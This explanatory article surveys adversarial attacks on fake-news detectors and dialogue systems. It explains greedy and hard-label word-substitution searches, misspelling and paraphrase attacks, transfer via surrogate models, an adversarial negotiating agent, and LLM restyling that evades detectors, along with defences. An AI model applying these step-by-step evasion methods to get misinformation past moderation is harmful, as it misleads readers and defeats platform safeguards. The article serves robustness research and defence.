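# Adversarial text attacks on fake-news detectors and dialogue systems

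## What are these systems, and what counts as an attack on them?

An adversarial text attack is a deliberate change of wording that makes a language-processing program err, even though the right answer for the text stays the same. The idea came from image recognition, where adding barely visible noise to a picture can make a neural network name the wrong object. Researchers who argue that text attacks matter for safety often cite fake-news detectors and dialogue systems. Fake-news detectors label a piece of writing as credible or not credible. Dialogue systems converse with people in ordinary language, and today's chatbots are the best-known examples.

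### From words to a decision

A detector is a text classifier, a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, here two. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) imagine a foreign actor who wants to cause panic with the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" Similar messages circulated in a misinformation campaign in Poland in 2020.

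The program first cuts the headline into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training. In the simplest detector that Przybyła and colleagues tested, each list holds 32 numbers. Two layers then process the lists, one forwards and one backwards, and produce 256 numbers that represent the whole text. A last layer turns those into two scores, one per class, scaled to add up to 1. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the headline scores 0.83 for "not credible".

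The program compares that score with a threshold, typically 0.5. If the score is higher, the program labels the headline "not credible" and the platform blocks it. An attacker might replace "approaching" with "coming". The headline still tells a reader the same thing, but the new word has a different list of numbers, which affects every later step of the calculation. If the score falls below the threshold, to 0.46 for example, the headline passes and the attack has succeeded.

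In a similar real case from the same work, a propaganda detector flagged a sentence opening "Despite the hysteria of the left" with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings and ended with one that replaced "Despite" with "Given". The detector then labelled the sentence free of propaganda, with 54.65% certainty. The swap slightly changes the sentence's logic by turning an obstacle into a reason, but the loaded phrase about hysteria remains, and a human judge would presumably still call the sentence propaganda.

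Choosing a threshold means choosing which errors to tolerate. According to the R Street Institute's *Meta's Bet on Decentralized Moderation Could Be Working*, Meta halved its wrongful removals in the United States between the end of 2024 and the end of March 2025, and said a main reason was that it now required more confidence before removing a post. Requiring more confidence means raising the threshold, which spares more innocent posts but also lets an attacker escape detection with a smaller reduction in the score. At a threshold of 0.9, the invented headline would go through unchanged.

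### What a detector can go by

Fake-news detectors differ in the evidence they use to score a text. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) divides the field into knowledge-based, context-based and style-based methods, and Przybyła and colleagues use the same division. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) adds a fourth category, methods based on the credibility of the source.

Style-based detectors use only the text. Their developers train them on articles from outlets of known reputation, hoping that unreliable writing has a recognisable style. This is plausible because, as *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) argues, publishers of false stories need a style that appeals to and persuades a wide audience. In the radioactive-dust headline, the cues would probably be the exclamation mark and the alarming vocabulary.

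A detector that judges whether claims are true needs evidence from outside the text. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program takes in a claim, retrieves evidence and then compares the two. For the headline, that would mean searching for reports of a fire at a Ukrainian plant. Context-based detectors look instead at how a story spreads, for instance who posted it, who shared it and what people replied.

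"Not credible" is a looser label than "false". BODEGA, a benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, has four detection tasks, but only the fact-checking labels depend on whether evidence refutes a claim. In the hyperpartisan-news task, an article's label depends on its publisher's overall bias. In the propaganda task, a sentence can use a propaganda technique and still be true. The fourth task defines a rumour as a report without a reliable source, and some rumours turn out to be right. A successful attack on one of these tasks therefore doesn't necessarily help a false claim pass as credible.

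Some platforms let a detector act alone, while others use it as a first filter and send the posts it flags to human reviewers. Besides removal, the EU's Digital Services Act counts demotion and demonetisation as content moderation, whether automated or not, according to the definition reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The effect of fooling a detector therefore depends on how the platform uses it. If the detector decides which posts to block, the fake post appears. If its score feeds into the ranking, the post keeps a place in people's feeds that it would have lost. If it fills the reviewers' queue, no reviewer opens the post, so later human review cannot catch the error.

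### Programs that converse

In their textbook chapter *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) distinguish chatbots from task-oriented systems. Chatbots, in the older sense of the word, imitate open-ended conversation. ELIZA, from 1966, played a psychotherapist by turning the user's own sentences back into questions. Task-oriented systems try to complete a task, and the classic design works by filling in a form. To book a flight, for example, the system asks questions until it has the departure city, destination, date and time, then makes the booking. Such systems handle customer service, travel planning, restaurant reservations and technical support (*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, 2025).

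Negotiation systems are a smaller family, and they matter here because they can lose. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, describe the purpose of these systems as helping people resolve conflicts or reach agreements. The standard laboratory version is a bargaining game, which Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) used as their test case in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*. Two parties divide some books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, adding up to 10. They have at most ten turns to agree, and if they don't, both get nothing. In one sample game, a person offers to take all three books and leave the rest, and the program accepts. The books are worth 6 to the person and the other items are worth 7 to the program, so both do well.

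Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text they receive. Jurafsky and Martin observe that modern systems combine aspects of both the chatbot and task-oriented traditions, and developers now build task-oriented systems on language models too. An attacker can give a language model nearly any text a person can type, whereas a form with blanks accepts only certain kinds of answer.

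### What the attacker changes and what the attacker can see

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples broadly, as inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Work on text usually adds the condition that the correct answer must stay the same. If *f* is the classifier under attack (the *victim model*), *x* the original text and *x′* the altered one, the attacker wants *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) while *x′* stays as close in meaning to *x* as possible. Without the requirement to preserve meaning, the task would be trivial, because anyone could get a false story past a detector by replacing it with a true one.

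The alteration made to a text is called a *perturbation*. It can change single characters ("ca||" for "call"), whole words ("coming" for "approaching") or sentence structure. Readers can see every change to a text, unlike the invisible noise that can be added to a picture, so whether the meaning has survived is always a matter of judgement. Attack programs have to estimate this with automatic measures of similarity. The *attack success rate*, called the confusion score in BODEGA, is the share of attacked texts on which the victim's decision changes.

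How hard an attack is depends largely on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output. If the output includes the confidence score, the attack is *score-based*. An attacker who tries a new word and sees the score fall from 0.83 to 0.71 knows that the word helped, even though the headline is still blocked. In a *hard-label attack*, the attacker sees only the decision. If both versions are labeled "not credible", the attacker learns almost nothing about which was closer to passing.

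*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the hard-label setting is more realistic for most public services, which generally do not disclose scores. Przybyła and colleagues chose a middle course for BODEGA, giving attackers the score, the training data and a general description of the model. They reason that a platform would not publish its model, but that an outsider can guess a good deal about it because developers tend to settle on the same few designs. Providing the score is generous, though, because a social network has no obvious reason to tell a poster how suspicious the post looked.

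An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can still build or borrow a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for preparing the attack. This works when the two models share weaknesses, and Xu and colleagues report that inputs made to mislead one model are likely to mislead others. *SHIELD* (2020), a paper on defending text classifiers, describes a version that needs no training, in which the attacker tries toxic comments on a public moderation service until one gets through, then posts that one elsewhere.

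Rehearsal is attractive because real services limit the number of attempts and charge for them. The *query budget* is the number of inputs an attacker may submit to the victim for each text, and it varies widely between studies. Bethany and colleagues allow 10 queries, Liu and colleagues allow 1,000 in several of their experiments, and BODEGA sets no limit but records how many each attack uses. Readers can learn little from comparing two success rates unless they know what each attacker could see and how many queries each could make.

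### Changing too easily and not changing enough

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, distinguish two faults that are often grouped together under "robustness". *Over-sensitivity* means that the output changes even though the meaning of the input has not. The detector that blocks "approaching" but passes "coming" is over-sensitive, and so is a support chatbot that answers a question properly but can't follow it when the customer swaps two words.

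*Over-stability* is the opposite failure, in which the output stays the same even though the meaning of the input has changed. For example, a detector that flags "Radioactive dust approaching" might also flag "No radioactive dust approaching" because the frightening words are the same. In Niu and Bansal's chatbot example, the request "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee", and a program that still promises to bring coffee has ignored the negation. Swapping "install" for "uninstall" in a technical-support conversation is a similar test.

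An over-stable reply does not meet the usual definition of an adversarial example, which requires that the correct answer stay the same when the text changes. Over-stability is still relevant because it and over-sensitivity can both come from a program's reliance on particular words, and because fixing one could worsen the other. For example, a detector trained to ignore small changes of wording may also learn to ignore the word "no".

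Both faults can occur without a malicious user. People put words in the wrong order, leave words out and make grammatical mistakes, and Niu and Bansal designed several of their tests to imitate these errors. In a conversation, an early misunderstanding can also get worse over later turns.

### Why these two applications

Many text classifiers have the same weaknesses but cause little concern. A program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, for example, can be just as easy to fool, but few people would gain from doing so.

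Przybyła and colleagues point out that people who write non-credible content have both a reason to experiment with a platform's filter and the opportunity to do so, since the platform accepts posts from the public. Bethany and colleagues consider propagandists who want a true report marked false as well as those who want a false report marked true. In both cases, the error affects readers who took no part in the exchange.

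Dialogue systems also accept text from anyone, and Cheng and colleagues note that malicious users may try to steer an agent for their own advantage. When a program bargains or grants refunds on someone's behalf, that person bears the loss. The harm to third parties is less clear when a chatbot is talking privately with one user. If the user coaxes an insult out of it, the insult mostly affects that user. The safety argument therefore rests mainly on replies that the user could turn against other people, and on bad replies that innocent users trigger with ordinary phrasing.

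### What counts as success

Anyone can check whether an attack on a fake-news detector worked, because someone has already labelled the text as credible or not credible. What counts as success depends partly on the attack's aim. In an *untargeted* attack, any changed decision counts, even one that corrects the detector's mistake and so doesn't help a propagandist. The *targeted* version in BODEGA counts only non-credible texts that the detector caught before the attack and lets through after it.

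Conversation has no such answer key because, as Xu and colleagues point out, no context has a single appropriate reply. A chatbot that answers a rephrased question in new words may have done nothing wrong. Researchers therefore define success by the attacker's goal. *Chat as Expected* (2020) reviews earlier work that includes attempts to disturb the reply, to draw out a specific offensive one and to obtain one chosen in advance. In the bargaining game, Cheng and colleagues measure success by subtracting the victim's score from the attacker's. What the attacker should say next depends on what the program has just said, so the researchers could not rely on altering a single sentence. Instead, they built an *adversarial agent*, a second program that conducts the whole conversation and is designed to leave the first one worse off.

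How dangerous a system looks can depend on what counts as a successful attack. He and Glass (2018) searched for inputs that would make a dialogue model produce a particular offensive sentence. Haochen Liu and colleagues (2019) accepted any reply with the same meaning as the target sentence. Their standard is easier for an attack to meet and probably more relevant, since an abusive message does harm however it is worded.

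## How can someone who sees only the output find wording that changes it?

After deciding what counts as success, the attacker searches for wording that achieves it by rewriting the text, submitting it and using the output to choose the next rewrite. This process is easiest to see with fake-news detectors because their output is a single label, sometimes with a score.

### The search problem

Liu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

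*x*\* = argmax Sim(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

Among the altered texts *x′* that get a different label from the original *x*, the attacker wants the one closest to *x* in meaning. The attacker can compute the similarity score, Sim, without querying the victim model. This is usually done by running both texts through a separate neural network, which turns each into a list of numbers, and comparing the lists.

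An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can follow its gradients and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, because pixel values are continuous. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* why this does not carry over to text. Text is made of symbols, and no word lies a tenth of the way from "approaching" to "coming". An attacker could shift the list of numbers that stands for a word, but the result usually matches no real word, and the nearest real word may be irrelevant. Any change to a text is also visible to some degree.

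The attacker must choose from a finite but enormous set of changes. Suppose that five words in a headline have 50 possible substitutes each. Counting the option of leaving a word alone, that makes 51⁵ versions, or about 345 million. With ten such words, the number of versions has 18 digits. Every practical method therefore tries only a tiny fraction of them.

### Replacing the word that matters most

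If the target model returns its score, attackers usually take a shortcut called *greedy search*. They find the word that affects the score most, replace it with the substitute that lowers the score most, and move on to the next word if the label hasn't changed.

An invented detector shows the steps. It is a linear classifier, meaning that each word has a fixed weight and the program simply adds the weights up. Positive weights count towards "not credible". "Shocking" has a weight of +1.5, "secret" +0.8 and "report" −0.5. The program also adds a constant of −0.6 to every text, which programmers call the bias (it has nothing to do with political bias). For the headline "Shocking secret report", the sum *z* is 1.2. The formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns that into a score between 0 and 1, here 0.77, and anything above 0.5 gets the label "not credible". The attacker knows none of the weights and sees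 only the last two columns of this table:

| Query | Text submitted | Sum *z* | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shocking secret report | 1.2 | 0.77 | not credible |
| 2 | secret report | −0.3 | 0.43 | credible |
| 3 | shocking report | 0.4 | 0.60 | not credible |
| 4 | shocking secret | 1.7 | 0.85 | not credible |
| 5 | surprising secret report | −0.1 | 0.475 | credible |

Removing "shocking" lowers the score by 0.34 and removing "secret" lowers it by 0.17, while removing "report" raises it. The attacker therefore replaces "shocking" with "surprising", which happens to have a weight of only +0.2, and the label flips on the fifth query. Deleting "shocking" had already flipped the label on the second query, but the attacker doesn't want to publish a headline without its main adjective and uses deletions only to measure each word's effect.

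*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes TextFooler, a program that works this way. (BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers adapt to tasks such as fake-news detection.) TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the score, and skips function words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them would break the grammar. For the top-ranked word, it looks up the 50 nearest synonyms. It discards any that are a different part of speech, and any that would leave the whole sentence below a minimum similarity to the original. Then it submits the sentence with each remaining synonym. If any of these versions flip the label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

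Ranking the words takes extra queries, but it makes the attack much more effective. Jin and colleagues tested a version of the program that picked words at random while changing the same share of each text. BERT still labelled 68.3% of sentences from film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when the program used the ranking.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, kept the two stages but took the substitutes from BERT, a model trained largely to predict missing words from their context. In the first stage, their program masks each word instead of deleting it. In the second, it leaves the original word in place, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. These substitutes suit the surrounding sentence better than entries from a synonym list, but Li and colleagues warn that they sometimes include antonyms or unrelated words.

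BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given" in the propaganda sentence from Przybyła and colleagues. "Given" fits the slot but isn't a synonym of "despite", so the sentence's logic changes a little. Masking each of the sentence's 23 words in turn takes 23 queries, so most of the program's 26 queries probably went to ranking the words, and "Given" must have been one of the first substitutes it submitted. The narrow final margin (54.65% for "no propaganda") is also expected, because the program stops at the first version that flips the label.

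Greedy search cannot go wrong on the invented detector, where each word adds its weight regardless of its neighbours. Real networks combine words, so a word that seemed unimportant may matter once another has changed. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, point out that greedy programs decide in advance the order in which they will change words, and change each position at most once. If a text has five replaceable words with 50 substitutes each, such a program can examine at most 251 of the 345 million possible versions.

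Lee and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead. Their program fits a statistical model to the scores it has received, uses the model to choose what to submit next, and revises its estimate of which positions matter as it goes. In their experiments, it succeeded more often than earlier programs with fewer queries. The success rates of greedy programs therefore probably understate what an attacker with access to scores can do.

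### When only the label comes back

Without scores, an attacker can't rank words by deleting them one at a time. Deleting "secret" from the invented headline leaves the label at "not credible", and so does deleting "report". In a long article full of alarming words, there may be no single deletion that changes the label.

In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) describe a program that alters the text until the label flips, then undoes as many of the changes as it can. After the flip, the attacker needs to see only the label, to check that undoing a change hasn't flipped it back.

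HQA-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, refines this approach. It first replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label flips. It then restores original words one at a time, choosing the word that brings the text closest to the original without flipping the label back. It recalculates after every restoration because restoring one word can change which is best to restore next. Earlier programs set the order once at the start of each pass.

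On the invented headline, HQA-Attack might change "report" to "account", then "secret" to "hidden", then "shocking" to "surprising". Suppose "account" has a weight of −0.2 and "hidden" has a weight of +0.3. The label then flips only at the third replacement. The program can restore "report" and "secret" without undoing the flip, but restoring "shocking" brings back the label "not credible". It ends with "surprising secret report", the same text that greedy search found, after seven queries instead of five.

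When HQA-Attack can't restore any more original words, it tries to improve the remaining substitutes. For each one, it samples five synonyms of the original word and keeps the closest in meaning that still changes the output. It then compares that word with five of its own synonyms to estimate which direction in word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words) leads back towards the original meaning. This estimate requires no queries because it depends only on similarity. Finally, the attack looks for a synonym in that direction that still changes the output.

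When Liu and colleagues attacked a small neural network, the random stage changed between 31% and 43% of the words, depending on the dataset. After the repairs, the finished texts differed from the originals in only 3% to 11% of words. Most of this reduction came from restoring original words. On long film reviews, the share of changed words fell from 31.0% to 3.9% when the program restored words and then picked the remaining substitutes at random, and to 3.3% with the full method. In one finished example, changing "enamored" to "enthralled" was enough to switch BERT's classification of a review from negative to positive.

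### Letters, words and whole sentences

The programs described so far replace words, but an attacker can also make smaller or larger changes. Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug ranks words by importance, then misspells the top ones by swapping two letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". This doesn't require a list of synonyms or a language model.

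Misspelling a word can change the output because of how many models store words. A detector with a fixed dictionary has one shared entry for all words outside it, so a misspelt "shocking" gets the same list of numbers as any other unknown string, and the detector loses the cue. BERT instead splits rare words into fragments, which should weaken the effect but not remove it, because the fragments of "shokcing" still differ from the entry for "shocking". Readers can see the misspelling but will usually read past it. Changing punctuation can also change the output. In one of the fact-checking examples that Przybyła and colleagues collected, replacing a comma with a question mark changed the verdict.

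Word replacement needs a source of substitutes and some check on grammar and meaning. A good substitute is hard to notice without the original for comparison, but a bad one stands out more than a typo. For example, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". Misspellings keep the text closer to the original than word replacement does, but they changed the label less often in tests by Przybyła and colleagues.

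Rewriting whole sentences takes the most preparation. Przybyła and colleagues tested a paraphrasing program called SCPN, whose developers had to create a large set of training paraphrases by translating between English and Czech. A fluent paraphrase shows no sign of tampering to a reader who hasn't seen the original, but it departs furthest from the original wording and can easily lose some of the meaning. SCPN also doesn't use the victim's scores; it produces about a dozen versions, any of which might fool the victim. Przybyła and colleagues think local changes worked better because they give the attacker many more candidates to try. A newer program, TREPAT, gets its rephrasings from a large language model.

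### Why longer texts take more queries

Greedy search uses one query per word to rank the words before it replaces any, and longer texts usually contain more cues to remove. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, the number of queries rose almost in proportion to length. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on 20-word review sentences, 1,134 on 215-word reviews and 4,403 on fake-news dataset articles averaging 885 words.

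By a rough calculation, ranking took about 885 of the 4,403 queries. The program replaced 11.7% of the words, or about 100 per article, which leaves around 35 queries for each replaced word. That is plausible if filtering shortens a list of 50 synonyms. BERT-ATTACK needed only 1,558 queries on the same dataset, mainly because it changed far fewer words (1.1%), so ranking made up more than half of its total.

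The number of queries in a hard-label search can grow faster than the length of the text. If *n* words have changed and, in every round, the program finds a word it can restore only on its last try, it makes *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 queries. Randomly replacing 31% of the words in a 215-word review changes about 67 words, and restoring them could take from 67 to 2,278 queries. Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries for the entire attack.

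These programs almost always fail when they are allowed very few queries. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) capped attackers at 10 queries per text. TextFooler then failed on every spam message and every text containing sensitive information, and BERT-ATTACK succeeded on at most 2.5% of the texts in any of those datasets. If a text is longer than ten words, ranking its words uses up all 10 queries before the program has tried a substitute.

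### Preparing the attack on another model

An attacker who can send only a few queries to the victim model can search for wording on a surrogate model, using its gradients and unlimited queries, and send the victim only the finished text. Researchers call this *transfer*. If two detectors both give "shocking" a high weight and "surprising" a low one, replacing the first word with the second may get the text past both.

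Wording that fools one model does not reliably transfer to others. Jin and colleagues took film reviews that had fooled one model and tested them on others, which labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. Those models were right on roughly 90% of unaltered reviews, so where transfer was weakest, the attack had almost no effect. Li and colleagues found similarly weak transfer on film reviews, as did Maheshwary and colleagues with their hard-label attack.

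One likely reason is that the search stops as soon as the label flips. A text that scores 0.475 on one detector only narrowly passes, so another detector with slightly different weights may still catch it. An attacker with a surrogate could keep searching after the label flips to widen the margin, but would have to change more words.

Attacks transferred better in textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the other models' accuracy fell from 84–89% before the attack to 49–68% on the altered examples. A fact-checking detector that compares a claim with evidence performs a similar task, so it may be more exposed to transferred attacks than a detector that relies on style. But the entailment sentences averaged only about eight words, which could account for part of the difference.

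Na and colleagues tested a stricter version in which the attacker gets no feedback from the victim and has one attempt. They trained the surrogate for the same task as the victim, but on a different dataset. Their program keeps the first half of the text and uses GPT-2, an older language model, to write a new second half, while the surrogate's gradients steer the choice of words towards the wrong label. It fooled detectors of sensitive information on 54.6% of texts in one dataset and 43.3% in another, but spam detectors on only 5.1% and 0.7%. Even when the attack succeeds, it replaces half the text, which is a much larger change than replacing "shocking" with "surprising".

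## Why do fake-news detectors depend on wording rather than truth?

Developers train a style-based detector only to predict a label. Both the truth of a story and the habits of the outlet that published it could predict that label, but a program can pick up the outlet's habits from text far more easily. As a result, replacing "approaching" with "coming" can change the detector's verdict.

### Learning to recognise the publisher

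Checking articles one by one is slow, so the makers of many datasets label whole outlets instead. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular dataset of this kind, which combines 21,417 true articles from Reuters with 23,481 articles from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Researchers routinely report scores above 98% on this dataset.

Verma first removed the obvious giveaways: topic labels that never overlap between the two classes, the word "Reuters", and thousands of duplicate articles. A linear classifier, like the invented detector in the previous section, still reached an F1 score of 0.981. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1, or 100 in some studies.) Its strongest signs of a true article included "said" and the names of weekdays, while its strongest signs of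 a fake one included "video", "featured image" and "Getty", the name of a photo agency. These words reflect how a news agency and a website put their pages together. Verma then deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words and retrained the classifier, which still reached 0.926. Removing a short list of cues is not enough, because house style affects the whole vocabulary.

The classifiers did little better than guessing on a different dataset of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Given one false and one true statement, they ranked the false one as more suspicious 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Verma acknowledges that moving from whole articles to single statements may account for part of this failure.

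Verma attributes this to the original collection, which contains no true and false articles from the same publisher. A rule that recognises Reuters would give the same answers on it as a rule that checks facts, and would be much easier to learn, so training does not favour checking facts. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, cites a result that fits this account from the 2017 stylometric study mentioned earlier. Writing style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with only 0.46.

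### Changing the facts while the score stays put

If a detector mainly recognises professional writing, a professionally written false story should pass. Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on Fakebox, a detector with a reported accuracy above 95%. Fakebox gives each article a score out of 100 for how closely it resembles real news writing. It labels articles scoring above 60 "impartial", those below 40 "biased" and those in between "unsure".

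Zhou and colleagues began with 6,335 unaltered articles from a public dataset:

| | Impartial | Biased | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real news (3,171) | 1,159 | 1,477 | 535 |
| Fake news (3,164) | 537 | 2,184 | 443 |

When Fakebox gave a verdict on an article, it was right 62.4% of the time. It labelled 68% of these articles "biased", including 80% of the fake news and 56% of the real news. Counting the cases where it was unsure, it was right on only 52.8% of articles. The real articles it flagged often contained words such as "Trump", "terror" and "prison", and many seemed amateurishly written.

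The researchers then edited real articles that Fakebox had rated impartial. In a story about Walmart and the Republican Party, they replaced "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout, and the score fell by 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping the subject and object of a sentence, so that a gangster shoots a policeman instead of the reverse, did not change the score. They also merged an article about Walmart, which scored 0.7151, with an unrelated one about local politics in Cleveland, which scored 0.7652. The merged article scored 0.8585, higher than either.

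A program that adds up evidence word by word would behave much like this. Changing the order of the words leaves the sum the same, and merging two professional-looking articles combines the evidence in their favour. If Fakebox used the invented detector's formula without the constant, converting the two articles' scores back into sums and adding them would give a predicted score of 0.89 for the merged article. An impartial article merged with a biased one should score between the two, as Zhou and colleagues found. This is only a rough check, since Fakebox may calculate its scores differently.

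All these edits change what the article says but not Fakebox's verdict, which makes them cases of over-stability. The Walmart edit would also defeat any detector that reads only the text, because nothing in the article reveals which company the story was originally about. The experiment shows that the failure happens but not how often, because the researchers made the edits by hand, reported scores for only a few of them and gave no success rate.

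### Changing the style while the facts stay put

The opposite experiment keeps the claims and changes the style. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. Their three datasets, each half real and half fake, contained 450 political articles from PolitiFact, 7,916 celebrity stories from GossipCop and 7,500 articles from a collection called LUN. All 13 detectors they tested did worse on the rewritten articles.

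The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and for SheepDog, the detector that Wu and colleagues built in response:

| Test set | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled articles | SheepDog, restyled articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 85.6 |

The largest fall, from 71.0 to 32.6, came when the researchers simply asked the language model Llama 2 whether LUN articles were real or fake. A program that gave every article the same label would score about 33. Scores probably fell most on LUN because its fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a distinctive style, so detectors trained on it have more style to learn.

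These drops measure how much a detector relies on style, not how much an attacker would gain. Half of the rewritten articles were true stories made to look like tabloid journalism, which would not help a propagandist get false stories published.

To build SheepDog, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in a sensational one. They then trained RoBERTa to minimise the sum of three penalties. The first is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second grows as the predictions for the two rewrites move away from the prediction for the original, which pushes the model to ignore tone. The third penalises wrong guesses about why an article is fake, such as a lack of credible sources. Almost all the benefit came from the rewrites. Removing them lowered the score on restyled LUN articles from 85.6 to 53.3, while removing the reasons lowered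 it only to 84.8. SheepDog also did at least as well as RoBERTa on unaltered articles.

The experiment depends on the rewrites keeping the original claims, but the evidence that they do is incomplete. GPT-3.5 itself checked sober-toned rewrites of the kind used for training and found the central claim preserved in 86% to 89% of comparisons. In one published sample, photos of someone smoking marijuana became photos of them "allegedly" smoking it, which makes the tone more sober but also weakens the claim.

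### Emotional tone as a cue

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested a simpler cue, sentiment. They told a language model to rewrite the PolitiFact and GossipCop articles used by Wu and colleagues in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. They expected detectors to associate negative language with fake news, so they first made the fake stories positive and the true ones negative. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. SheepDog lost less, 11.5 and 6.4 points, so training it to ignore one kind of restyling had only partly protected it against another.

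Neutral language turned out to be the best disguise, at least against Llama 3.1, which the researchers prompted without further training. On GossipCop, the model had originally caught 267 fake articles and accepted 633 true ones. Rewriting them changed its verdicts as follows:

| New tone | Fake articles now accepted (of 267) | True articles now rejected (of 633) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 128 | 81 |
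| Positive | 26 | 260 |
| Negative | 34 | 299 |

Not all detectors trained for the task tended to label calm prose as true. On the neutral version of GossipCop, SheepDog flagged 96% of the fake articles but also 93% of the true ones. One possible reason is that machine rewriting leaves traces in the text. Lai cites earlier work in which detectors misclassified true news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. Some of the lost accuracy in these experiments may therefore come from the rewriting itself rather than the new tone.

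The remedy, called AdSent, rewrites every article in a neutral tone, both before training and before the detector classifies it, which removes any tone an attacker chose. Llama 3.1 trained this way scored 87.8 on the neutral PolitiFact articles, compared with 59.3 for the untrained model and 83.0 for SheepDog. On GossipCop it scored 78.3, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model and 39.6 for SheepDog. It also beat SheepDog on the PolitiFact articles restyled by Wu and colleagues' method, and matched it on the originals.

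The PolitiFact comparison is limited evidence because the test set has only 90 articles, and AdSent's lead over SheepDog on the neutral versions amounts to four of them. AdSent also uses a much larger model, which could explain part of its lead. This time a human expert checked the facts, but compared only 30 rewrites with their originals. The expert found no factual changes in the ten neutral rewrites but found changes in three of the ten negative ones, mostly because the rewriting model had altered quotations.

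### How much style explains

Restyling experiments show that tone and style affect verdicts. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates this dependence. They used a language model to rewrite articles so that each label had its own cue during training, such as a formal tone for one label and an informal tone for the other, then reversed the pairing in the test. DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, normally got 80.2% of articles right, averaged over 16 datasets. With tone reversed, it got 6.7% right. Since that is far worse than guessing, the model must have been relying on tone almost every time. Training on articles with a planted sentiment cue also made it better at an unrelated task, telling positive from negative text.

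This design exaggerates the problem, because few real datasets pair a cue with a label so consistently. When Wan and colleagues relied on the articles' existing sentiment instead, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on a dataset of Twitter rumours but rose slightly on GossipCop. Planted cues changed accuracy much less for language models that the researchers only prompted. These models had no training phase in which to learn the false pairing, but they were already poor detectors, at 54% and 59% accuracy.

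Style may not fully explain the errors of more recent models. Lai gave true stories to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of the hard news, and DeepSeek showed a similar gap. Claude and Gemini made few errors on either kind of story. If style were the cause, rewriting entertainment stories as hard news should have reduced the errors, but in a test with 50 such stories, DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 10% and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. The models' stated reasons often had more to do with subject matter, such as the difficulty of verifying claims about private lives.

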